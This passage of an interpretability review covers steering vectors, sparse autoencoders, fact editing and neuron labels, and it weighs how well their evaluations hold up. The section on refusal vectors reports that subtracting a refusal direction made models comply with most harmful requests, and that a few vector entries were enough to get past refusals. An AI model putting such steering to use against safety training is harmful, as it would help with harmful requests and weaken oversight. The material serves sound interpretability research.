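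However, the new vectors were much less efficient than the first. They were longer, and those that the researchers shortened to length 7 no longer had any effect. Ordinary difference-of-means vectors may therefore still be special in how much effect they have for their length, even if others also work.

### How different refusal vectors reach the output

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, traced how adding a steering vector affects a model's internal processing. They studied refusal, where steering clearly works. Subtracting a difference-of-means vector made three models comply with 80% to 85% of harmful requests, and adding it cut their compliance with harmless requests to 3% or less. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, they also trained two vectors by gradient descent, one on responses with the desired behaviour and one on pairs of contrasting responses.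 Cosine similarities between the vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42.

Cheng and colleagues treated each model as a network of connections between its components and estimated how much each connection contributed to the steering effect. They looked for a circuit, a small set of connections that reproduced at least 85% of the effect while everything else kept its unsteered value. About 10% of the connections were enough. Circuits for different vectors shared about 90% or more of the smaller circuit's connections. A circuit found with one vector also reproduced most of the effect of the others, while random circuits twice as large reproduced less than 10%.

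An attention head computes how much to read from each earlier position and what to copy from there. They also found that freezing the first computation at its unsteered values reduced the steering effect by 8.8% on average, while freezing the second reduced it by 64%. The vectors therefore work mostly by changing what the heads copy, along with changes in the layers between attention steps.

Cheng and colleagues could set 85% to 96% of each vector's entries to zero, depending on the model, and keep most of the effect. In Llama, nine of 3,072 entries did almost as well as the whole difference-of-means vector at getting past refusals on one benchmark. The entries that mattered also overlapped between vectors more than chance would predict. This resembles a useful part plus a remainder that makes little difference, although setting an entry to zero doesn't prove that it was in the null space.

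These findings are about how steering works. Cheng and colleagues selected the circuits by how well they reproduced the steered output, at one layer per model and for one behaviour. The results don't show that an unsteered model refuses through the same mechanism, or that any of the three vectors is the model's own representation of refusal.

The tracing also helps explain why words read directly from a vector can mislead, since a vector may only become readable after later layers have transformed it. For one trained vector in Gemma, applying the output layer directly gave fragments such as "httphttps". After the vector passed through the copying step of one attention head, the most likely tokens included "prohibition" and "forbidding". Cheng and colleagues picked such examples from each head's top 20 tokens, so the full lists are less coherent.

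### Turning a steering vector back into text

Another way to interpret a vector is to look for text that produces it. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, trained a copy of Qwen3.6-27B to write such text. The copy receives a vector v and writes a passage, which they then run through the original model without steering. The reward is the highest cosine between v and the original model's activations on that passage. Anyone can check the result by rerunning the passage through the original model and measuring the cosine.

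De Schamphelaere and colleagues tested this on 334 difference-of-means vectors, built for text concepts from the steering benchmark AxBench, and on 119 vectors trained by gradient descent to produce behaviours such as persona traits. A separate language model read eight passages for each vector and chose the matching concept from ten candidates, so random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

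| Source of the passages | Difference-of-means vectors (%) | Gradient-trained vectors (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained text generator | 95.8 | 83.7 |
| Natural language autoencoder, which describes an activation in words | 92.8 | 85.7 |
| Best matches in 10 million tokens of web text | 61.4 | 51.3 |
| Output of the steered model | 85.6 | 86.8 |
| Same generator before training | 19.5 | 13.2 |

This result is far better than one would expect from the nearest-word method, and the generator had never seen a steering vector in training. But choosing the right concept from ten is easier than naming it. A passage about villains would be enough to pick "evil" over nine unrelated options, even if the vector were about melodrama.

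The generator also searches for text that activates the vector, and that text may not reflect how the vector changes the output. For the difference-of-means vectors, the generator's passages identified the concept more often than the steered model's output did. One likely reason is that these vectors are computed from activations on text about the concept, whether or not they steer well. For the gradient-trained vectors, which are trained for their effect on the output, the steered text identified the concept slightly more often. The cosine depends on every part of v, including any part that the later layers ignore. In the two-number example, (2, 0) and (0, 2) have the same effect on the score, but a text generator would search for different text to match each.

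A model's own description of a vector can show a similar mismatch. Researchers built an "evil" vector for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from the difference between its activations on evil and normal answers. Steering with the vector worked, in that a language model grading the answers scored them 93 out of 100 for evil on average. When the researchers asked the steered model to describe itself, its replies fitted the label but were somewhat incoherent.

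They then taught the unsteered model a new word for the vector's effect. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained only the word's embedding, on answers the model had written under steering. When asked about the word, the model mainly described existential dread, followed by evil. When they trained the word on the original evil answers instead, the model described it as evil.

To check the description, the researchers prompted the model to be "dreadful but not evil". These answers scored only 19 for evil, but their activations pointed along the "evil" vector about as strongly as those of the steered answers. So the vector responds to gloomy text that contains little evil. It is less certain that the vector represents dread more than evil, because answers prompted to be "evil but not dreadful" matched it almost as strongly. The label "evil" describes the vector's effect on the output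 well enough, but it is too narrow to describe what activates the vector. The label "sycophancy" was too narrow in the same way, because that vector also responded to warmth.

### Where a fact is and where an edit works

Researchers also change models by editing their weights, and they have often taken a successful edit as proof that they found the right place. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* tested this assumption on 652 facts in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, by comparing where a method called causal tracing located each fact with where it was easiest to overwrite.

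In causal tracing, researchers add random noise to the embeddings of the fact's subject. In one example, the noise cut the probability that GPT-J would place the Space Needle in Seattle from 0.923 to 0.001. The researchers then restore the original activations in a few neighbouring layers and measure how much the probability recovers. If restoring some layers recovers most of it, those layers carry information about the fact.

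"Does Localization Inform Editing?" (Hase et al., 2023) used ROME, which changes the weights of one layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer. It measured an edit's success as (p′ − p)/(1 − p), where p and p′ are the probabilities of the false answer before and after the edit. At layer 6, the usual place for ROME, edits worked slightly less well on facts that causal tracing located there (a correlation of −0.13). Across the layers tested, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

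Part of the reason is that ROME worked almost everywhere. Its average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. The researchers therefore also tried using four editing methods to erase facts, strengthen them and make the model answer correctly despite the noise. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in these tests on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The experiments used short factual prompts and an older model, so the exact figures may not carry over to current models.

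The paper suggests that an edit in one layer can override information that the model has built up in other layers. Wang and Veitch later found that the best edits to random attention heads often worked as well as edits to heads chosen by probes. They explain that the chosen heads had looked special at first because the standard method selects heads and builds their steering vectors from the same activations. In heads where true and false answers are hard to separate, this method produces a noisy vector, so steering fails even if a better vector would have worked.

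Causal tracing could still be right about where GPT-J carries a fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* concludes that tracing tests where the information is during a normal run, while editing tests where a change has the desired effect. If so, a successful edit, whether at the traced layer or elsewhere, neither confirms nor refutes the tracing result.

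## Sparse autoencoders: dictionaries that score well with random parts

Probing, steering and fact editing all start from something the researcher has chosen to look for, such as formality or the location of the Space Needle. With a sparse autoencoder (SAE), researchers can search activations without choosing a concept in advance. An SAE is a second network trained to rebuild a model's activations using only a few directions at a time from a large dictionary. Researchers then read the texts that activate each direction and try to label it.

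### More features than dimensions

The method relies on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network can represent more features than its activations have numbers. If so, an activation x is a sum

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ,

where fⱼ is the direction of one feature and aⱼ is its strength. The number of features, m, is much larger than the length of x, but on any one input almost all the strengths are zero.

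Two numbers can hold three features in this way if the features' directions are spread evenly around a circle, as (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87) are. If only the first feature is active, with strength 2, the activation is (2, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1, so ignoring negative values recovers the right feature at the right strength. But if all three features are active at equal strength, they cancel out to (0, 0). Superposition therefore works only when few features are active together.

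An SAE has two parts. The encoder computes z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation as x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec. Each column of W_dec is one direction in the dictionary, and the matching number in z is the strength of that entry. Training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

which is the squared error plus a penalty on the total strength of the entries. In the example, an encoder that uses the three directions as its weights turns (2, 0) into z = (2, 0, 0), and the decoder turns this back into (2, 0).

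Newer designs enforce sparsity in other ways. TopK keeps only the k largest values in z for each activation. BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a whole batch, so some activations keep more entries than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each entry. The loss in these designs does not depend on what the model later does with the activation.

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare the dictionary with, so researchers usually rely on four indirect scores.

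| Score | What it measures | Value with nothing learned |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | How closely the SAE rebuilds activations | 0 |
| Automated interpretability | How well a language model, given an entry's label, predicts which texts activate the entry | 0.5 |
| Sparse probing | How well the best single entry separates texts with a property from texts without it | 0.5 |
| Causal editing | Whether swapping entries changes one fact and leaves others alone | About 0.5 |

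The editing test might change some of the entries active on "Paris" to the values they have on "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The score averages success at changing the target fact and success at preserving the others. An edit that does nothing therefore scores about 0.5, because it preserves all the other facts without changing the target.

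### SAEs on networks with random weights

An SAE can score well on interpretability even when the network it was trained on has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. One copy was the model before training. In the others, they replaced the trained weights with random ones that had the same mean and variance, either including or excluding the word embeddings.

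They also needed a case in which the method should fail, so they replaced each word's embedding in the trained model with fresh random noise, giving the same word a different input each time it appeared. Labels for the SAEs from this control scored close to chance. At the largest model size, labels for the random networks scored about as well as labels for the trained one, but at the smallest size they scored worse.

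The likely reason is that each word still gets its own pattern of numbers, as with the probe on BERT with random weights. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, one entry responded to the word "trainers", whether it meant tennis coaches, medical simulators or running shoes. Its automatic label began with people who train others, which fits only the coaches. An entry like this can score well because a word is easy to recognise, but it needs no computation beyond telling words apart.

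Heap and colleagues could tell the trained networks from the random ones with another measure, the entropy of an entry's activation across words, which is low if the entry responds to a single word and high if it responds to many. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models but tended to stay low in the random ones. Some entries in the trained model had both high entropy and an accurate label, which suggests that they responded to a meaning shared by many words. Heap and colleagues call this analysis preliminary and don't claim that SAEs fail to find learned features.

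The result may also depend on the kind of data. In earlier work on chess, SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. In language, a rare word often already corresponds to a meaningful concept, so an SAE can find something to label even when the network is random. A chess concept such as a fork, by contrast, has no single symbol in the input.

### Recovering features that are known in advance

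Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. These features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and each activation combined about 20 of them. They gave the SAEs the correct settings of 3,200 dictionary entries and a target of 20 active at once. They measured the cosine similarity between each true feature and its closest dictionary entry.

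When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and a fourth design, Matryoshka, recovered almost none, though they explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 features matched a dictionary entry with a cosine similarity above 0.8. In a more realistic version, where some features were much rarer than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them the most common ones.

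An SAE can rebuild activations without finding the right features because different dictionaries can produce the same sum. For example, the activation (2, 2) equals both 2 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1) and 2 × (1, 1). The second version needs one dictionary entry instead of two, so training for sparsity favours it even if the model uses (1, 0) and (0, 1) separately.

The artificial task may be unusually hard, however. It has one active feature for every five dimensions, whereas the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on a real model used one active entry for about every 14 dimensions. They argue that real data would be harder still because real features are correlated. Correlation may make the task harder, but having fewer active features per dimension would make it easier, and nobody knows how many features are active in a real model.

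A separate benchmark used correlated features. With 20 active entries, TopK's average best cosine was 0.64, against 0.31 to 0.44 for the other designs. Explained variance ranked all four designs in the same order as cosine did, so it may be useful for comparing SAEs, even though a high value doesn't prove that an SAE has found the true features.

### Freezing part of the dictionary

Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs with 73,728 entries on real activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, which have 2,304 numbers each. They also trained three baselines, each with one part restricted. In the frozen decoder baseline, the decoder's directions are random and fixed, but the encoder learns when to use each one. In the frozen encoder baseline, what each entry responds to is random and fixed, and training changes only the entry's threshold and the decoder's directions. In the soft-frozen decoder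 baseline, the decoder's directions can change but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

The paper's main result is that these baselines match fully trained SAEs, with 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. The baseline score for probing comes from the frozen decoder, and the other two come from the soft-frozen decoder. The table lists each baseline's results separately for BatchTopK SAEs with about 160 active entries.

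| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder, cosine at least 0.80 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Soft-frozen decoder, cosine at least 0.90 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| Soft-frozen decoder, cosine at least 0.95 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| Frozen decoder, uniformly random directions | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| Frozen decoder, random directions spread like real activations | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
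| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Despite its name, the soft-frozen decoder still has considerable room to learn. A direction of length 1 that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point r can be written as 0.8r + 0.6u, where u can be any direction of length 1 perpendicular to r. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.02 with any given feature, but training can raise this to about 0.6 by aligning u with the feature.

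Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within reach of any soft-frozen entry is below 10⁻³¹⁵. They conclude that the baseline must succeed by combining nearly random directions. The calculation shows that an entry kept within the allowed distance of its starting direction is very unlikely to match the feature exactly. It doesn't rule out a cosine of 0.6 with the feature, which may well be enough for a successful edit.

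The editing scores suggest that the learned part matters. Requiring a cosine of 0.95 still leaves a perpendicular part of length 0.31, and the score falls only to 0.681. Freezing the decoder entirely lowers it to 0.562. An edit that does nothing would score 0.5, so the 0.95 baseline keeps about 82% of the trained SAE's advantage over doing nothing, and the frozen decoder keeps about 28%. Some of that 28% may come from the test itself, which trains a mask to choose the entries to swap and so can search for a useful combination of random directions.

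In the other two settings, layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, the editing scores are hard to use because they are all close to the score for doing nothing. Fully trained SAEs scored between 0.51 and 0.53, and the baselines scored between 0.48 and 0.52.

The probing and interpretability scores depend on when an entry is active, which the encoder determines. The frozen encoder is the stricter control for both, since the frozen and soft-frozen decoders leave the encoder free to learn. It reached 0.638 on probing, and about 30% of its entries scored above 0.7 on interpretability. The trained SAE clearly did better, with 0.721 on probing and an average interpretability score of 0.90. The frozen encoder still scored well above chance on probing because, among tens of thousands of entries with random activation patterns, a few will track almost any property by luck, and sparse probing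 picks out the best.

Across all the settings, fully trained SAEs beat the baselines by a statistically significant margin in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Each comparison used only three training runs per SAE, so the remaining cases are weak evidence that trained SAEs and baselines perform equally well. It is therefore too strong to say that the fully frozen baselines "match" trained SAEs, but the gaps are small enough to undermine the usual argument from high scores. If random directions reach 0.69 on probing, a score of 0.72 does not show that an SAE has found the directions the model uses.

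The controls don't show that any particular entry is meaningless. The scores are averages over many entries or properties, and a dictionary could contain thousands of directions that the model uses alongside many that it doesn't. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the evaluations, not of SAEs themselves. To argue that a particular feature is meaningful, a researcher would need evidence about that feature, such as how the effect of ablating it compares with that of ablating a random direction chosen with equal care.

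### Tests that random dictionaries fail

Some tests do distinguish trained dictionaries from random ones. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes one that uses a task in which a model must work out who receives something in a sentence with two names. When researchers tried to control the model's answer by changing only a few entries, a dictionary with a frozen random decoder did markedly worse than trained ones. The researchers already knew a good deal about how the model solves this task, so they had more to check the dictionary against.

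*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) used SAE entries to find matching items in formal mathematics, code and other fields. As a control, the researchers used a random encoder with the same number of entries (131,072) and the same sparsity. Before running the control, they decided what result would make them give up their claim about learned features. The SAE outperformed the random encoder in 16 of 17 comparisons and tied in the other. This is good evidence that training made the entries more useful for matching, but the entries could be a useful index of the input without being what the model computes with.

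Researchers can also train the same SAE twice from different random starting points and compare the dictionaries. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, did this for one layer of Pythia-160M and paired the entries one to one. The pairs' similarity scores formed two clusters, one high and one lower, so only some entries had a close match in the other dictionary.

The amount of training also affects this comparison. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* found that when computing power was limited, reconstruction could appear to stop improving while two dictionaries were still barely more alike than random ones. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* trained SAEs for longer on a small transformer that does modular arithmetic. Reconstruction levelled off within 20 epochs (passes through the data), but agreement between dictionaries kept rising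 for more than 1,000 epochs, to 2.44 times the random level. Some dictionaries that look arbitrary may therefore just need more training. But agreement doesn't prove that the model uses an entry, since two SAEs could both pick up the same pattern in the text.

### Do interpretable features steer better?

People often want interpretable features so that they can control a model. An SAE entry's decoder direction can serve as a steering vector. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared this use of SAEs with other methods in two Gemma 2 models. They took 500 concepts per layer from the automatic labels of existing SAEs and generated texts with and without each concept.

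The detection score is AUROC on new texts. For steering, a language model gave each output three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The output's score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes the score zero.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights | – | 0.615 |
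| ReFT-r1, a vector trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE entry chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE entry chosen using example texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

Choosing SAE entries by how well they separated the example texts raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse. The improved score was still only just above that of a word-counting classifier that did not use the model's activations. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but one of the worst for steering, as expected from the earlier comparisons of probes and steering vectors.

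The test partly measured the quality of the labels. An entry with the wrong label could steer the model effectively towards something else and still get a low score. Wu and colleagues say the automatic labels often describe individual words and miss more abstract concepts, and they attribute at least some of the SAEs' poor performance to this.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* whether SAEs with better interpretability scores also work better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity, and compared every pair. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between interpretability and steering performance was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. So, ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE in a pair was also better for steering about 65% of the time. The relationship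 was strongest in the sparsest SAEs, where τ was 0.54.

They then selected entries likely to have a strong effect by amplifying each one and favouring those that most raised or lowered the log-probability of the model's most likely next token. Average steering scores roughly doubled or more, rising from 0.133 to 0.328 in Gemma-2-2B. The correlation between steering score and interpretability fell to 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

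This doesn't quite show that interpretability is irrelevant among the entries that steer best. Wang and colleagues recalculated the steering score for the selected entries but kept the interpretability score of the whole SAE, and the selected entries could be much more or less interpretable than average. The study also compares one SAE with another, so it can't show whether entries with better labels steer better within a single SAE.

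Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, got much better steering by changing how they chose and labelled entries. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For every entry in an SAE for Gemma-2-9B, they measured how well its activity across a post predicted each tag. They dropped tags with too few posts and entries with little effect on the output, then kept the 50 best pairs of entry and tag per forum. For several forums, average steering scores came close to AxBench's LoRA result of about 0.6 for this model and were well above its result for difference-of-means vectors, though prompting was still better.

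The scores can't be compared directly with LoRA's, because Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's scores from AxBench, which used different concepts. Their method could also keep only the topics with a well-matched entry, while AxBench required an answer for every concept on its list. Some of their topics were probably easier too, since prompting scored higher on them than on the original labels.

Better labels and easier topics don't explain the whole improvement. With the original automatic labels, the entries chosen by the method still steered better than random ones, even without the filter for effects on the output, when entries were chosen only by what they responded to. A close match with a human tag therefore seems to be a useful sign that an entry will steer, although AxBench found no such benefit from its own example texts.

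Two SAE entries can both detect a concept well, yet one can be much weaker at steering. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) asked AI agents to find the best entry for each of 20 concepts among the 131,072 in an SAE. On detection, where 100 means perfectly separating texts with the concept from other texts, the best agent scored 92.9, close to the 98.9 of entries chosen by experts. On steering, which was scored only for effects beyond those of a random direction of the same length, the best agent scored 31.5 and the experts' entries 57.8. Some of the experts' entries had an advantage in steering because they came from public collections of features already known to steer well.

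## Labels on neurons and features: what it responds to and what it does

An SAE dictionary with 131,072 entries is too large for anyone to read through, so researchers usually have a language model label the features. They run a large collection of text through the network they are studying and save the passages on which each feature is most active. A second model then writes a short description of what these passages have in common. To score the label, researchers give it to a language model along with new passages and have the model predict how active the feature will be on each word. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, which is 1 for a perfect linear match and 0 if the two are unrelated. Researchers label neurons in the same way.

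Suppose a feature has an activation of 8 on "coffee", 4 on "coffin" and 0 on every other word. The passages that activate it most are all about coffee, so it gets the label "coffee". On the sentence "She drank coffee near the coffin", a model using that label to predict the activations might give 10 for "coffee" and 0 for the other five words. The correlation with the actual activations, (0, 0, 8, 0, 0, 4), is still 0.88, and on sentences that mention coffee but not coffins it is 1. Coffins are rare in most text, so the label would get an almost perfect score.

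In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) describe trying to replicate Anthropic's work on SAEs in Llama 3.1, an open model. They found a "coffee" feature that also activated on "coffin". The two words share their first four letters, so the feature may partly track spelling. They reproduced the basic results, extracting features and steering with them, but steering depended heavily on the layer, the strength and the context, and features with similar themes were hard to tell apart. They call the study an initial stress test, and it doesn't show how many features have labels as incomplete as "coffee".

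Automatic labels for the same feature can also disagree. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, lists two labels for a feature in GPT-2 Small, one about couples or pairs in the context of various activities and the other about personal relationships and marriage. A passage about two tennis partners fits only the first label, so checking whether the feature activates on such passages would help show which label is better. If the passages that activate it most strongly are all about married couples, they fit both labels and don't help to choose between them.

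### Labels that fit only one kind of text

The choice of texts can change a label completely. In a collection of café reviews, the imaginary feature's most active passages would be about coffee, but in a collection of funeral notices they would be about coffins. Each label would score well on held-out passages from its own collection, so that test would not reveal the problem.

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) described this problem in a real network. A neuron could appear to encode one simple concept when it encoded something far more complex, and the apparent concept could change with the dataset. They attributed this to the geometry of BERT's embedding space and to common text collections, which cover only a small portion of possible English sentences. Linear combinations of activations produced the same illusion, so studying directions instead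 of single neurons does not avoid it. They advised testing an interpretation on several datasets.

A label can also go wrong when two things usually appear together, as birds and branches do in photographs. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, labelled SAE features from the image encoders of two models that take images and text. One method gave a model the five images that most activated a feature. The other, steering, added the feature's direction to the activations for a blank white image and asked the model what it saw. For one feature, the five images led to a label about a bird perched among blossoms, while steering led to one about a tangle of thin branches with berries.

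Ferrando and colleagues then examined the 300 features on which the two methods differed most by one of their scores. In one of the models, InternVL3, when a heatmap marked where each feature was active, labels based on the images named an animal instead of the background for 125 of these features. When they hid the inactive parts of the images, the number fell to 19. They chose these 300 features because the methods disagreed on them, so the mistake is probably much rarer among features in general.

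One way to test a label is to generate new images from it and check whether they activate the feature more than random images do. On this test in InternVL3, labels from steering had an AUROC of 0.655, compared with 0.775 for labels from images with heatmaps and 0.833 for labels based on both. The steering labels may have scored lower because steering on a blank image produces vague labels. But steering also shows how the feature changes the model's description, which need not match what activates the feature.

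### What a neuron adds to the output

The inputs a neuron responds to can seem unrelated even when its effect on the output is the same. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), an Anthropic study published in November, found that neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the token "John" both in a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. An existing automatic label for the neuron, based on when it activates, doesn't mention John.

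This neuron belongs to one of the model's MLP layers, which process each position separately between the attention steps. If x is the activation that enters the layer, a neuron of this type computes

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

and adds a × w to the residual stream. Training fixes the vectors g, u and w. The function SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative numbers into almost zero, so the first factor acts as a gate. When the gate is open, the sign of u · x decides whether the neuron adds a positive or a negative multiple of w. The "John" neuron's gate opens only when its activation is negative, so a researcher has to look at −w to find the name.

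An activation-based label describes only what makes the activation a large, while an output label describes what a × w does to the rest of the computation. The same word can be used for either kind of label. Shone and Dunlap's neuron makes the name "John" more likely to come next. Neuronpedia labels an SAE feature from an earlier layer of the same model "John" because the feature is active when the name appears in the text. If a catalogue labelled both "John" without saying which kind of label each was, readers couldn't tell which one responds to the name and which one makes it more likely to come next.

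Two neurons with the same input label can have opposite effects. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) compared neurons' input and output weights in 12 models. Some neurons detect a direction and add more of it to the residual stream, while others detect it and reduce it. The first type was most common in the early-middle layers, and later layers tended towards the second.

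As with the refusal vectors, later layers transform a neuron's output vector before it reaches the output, which the logit lens ignores. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a method that takes the later layers into account. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is meant to show which concepts a model is ready to put into words. For layer ℓ, it uses the matrix

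J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final/∂h_ℓ,

which contains the average change in each number of the final activation, h_final, per small change in each number of the activation at layer ℓ. The average runs over many positions in many texts. If W is the matrix that turns final activations into token scores, the logit lens computes Ww for a neuron's output vector w, while the J-lens computes WJ_ℓw.

For example, suppose each activation has two numbers, the score for "John" equals the second number, and the later layers add the first number to the second. The logit lens gives "John" a score of 0 for the vector w = (1, 0). The later layers turn w into J_ℓw = (1, 1), so the J-lens gives "John" a score of 1. If the later layers instead add the first number in half of all contexts and subtract it in the other half, the average effect is 0, and so is the J-lens score, even though w changes the score for "John"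 in every context.

Very noisy sensitivities at some positions can also distort the average, as Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates*. Their improved version groups similar activations, computes a separate matrix for each group and combines the matrices using learned weights, which mostly serve to discard the bad groups. This version revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

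Shone and Dunlap interpreted output vectors with the J-lens and looked for neurons that added two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once. They found this in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This result is much more favourable to neurons than earlier work, partly because the test is different. The "John" neuron passes, although it responds to unrelated inputs. A neuron that adds one concept when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative would also pass, since it never adds both at once.

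The J-lens also expresses every effect as a list of tokens. If a neuron promoted "John" and also redirected attention in a later layer, the list might show only the name, so the neuron would seem to have one role. The result is thus good evidence that few neurons promote two unrelated sets of words at the same time, but weaker evidence that few neurons have two roles.

### Are most neurons legible?

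Many researchers had given up on single neurons by 2023. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron was not "a natural unit for human understanding" and turned to SAEs. In the small model it studied, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project from the same year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

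Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in October 2026 that these results were misleading. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata describes preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B in which roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) had one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so had two related jobs, and only 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata credits the improvement to better tools and to modern models, which are easier to interpret.

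A neuron's label can depend on the tool used to produce it. One neuron for the Titanic also detected when the next word would be "boat", which accounted for many of the activations that had seemed unrelated to the ship. The labelling tool had missed this because it considered only the text before each activation. In other cases, the things a neuron detects are related through its training history. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

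Someone who knows this history can reasonably say that the neuron has one job with offshoots, but someone who sees only the passages might count two. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% depends on what counts as one thing and on how many weak activations the audit includes, and considers why things share a neuron more important than the exact figure. This is fair, but the more loosely "related" is defined, the easier it is to link any two sets of passages. The significance of the 90% therefore depends on how often the same audit would find one main job in a random mixture of neurons.

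A neuron is "legible" here if someone can state its main job and its strong activations fit that statement. So the term mainly means that the neuron's label is accurate. A person could understand every neuron in this sense and still not know how the network combines them to reach an answer.

Goodfire followed the essay with a technical study of another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token through a few of many small sub-networks, called experts. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) makes three arguments for studying neurons. The first is that few of them matter at any one time. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

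They also traced which earlier parts of the network drove each neuron and which later parts used its output, and grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. AI agents then ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Using a description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Models could also use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Tigges and colleagues add that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

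The comparison with random text is an easy test. A "coffee" label would pass it even if the feature also activated on coffins, because random passages seldom mention either. Writing new text for a neuron is a harder test, because the description has to work beyond the passages it was based on. But text written to fit a description can't reveal activations that the description leaves out.

*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a LessWrong post of 14 November, makes a broader version of this objection, arguing that the case for legible neurons depends on which texts Goodfire used. Researchers want interpretability partly to anticipate unexpected behaviour, so success on ordinary text may be weak evidence about the situations that matter most. The post proposes tests on nonsense, system prompts, prompts that try to bypass a model's safety training,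 and invented patterns that the model can learn only from the prompt. It also suggests checking whether an interpretation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. Bolukbasi and colleagues' result makes this a serious objection, but only the proposed tests would show whether Goodfire's descriptions fail in the same way.

*Neurons Speak in Ranges* offers evidence against giving a neuron a single label. Across several models and datasets, it found that even the neurons most strongly associated with a concept consistently responded to others as well. However, the activations for each concept tended to fall within their own range, with little overlap. These results are compatible with Goodfire's findings if the strongest range has one meaning and weaker ranges have others. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons had most of their influence in the top and bottom 3% of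 their activations, and that these strong activations were also the easiest to describe. Ignoring the weaker activations makes little difference on average, but they could still have a large effect on a rare kind of text.

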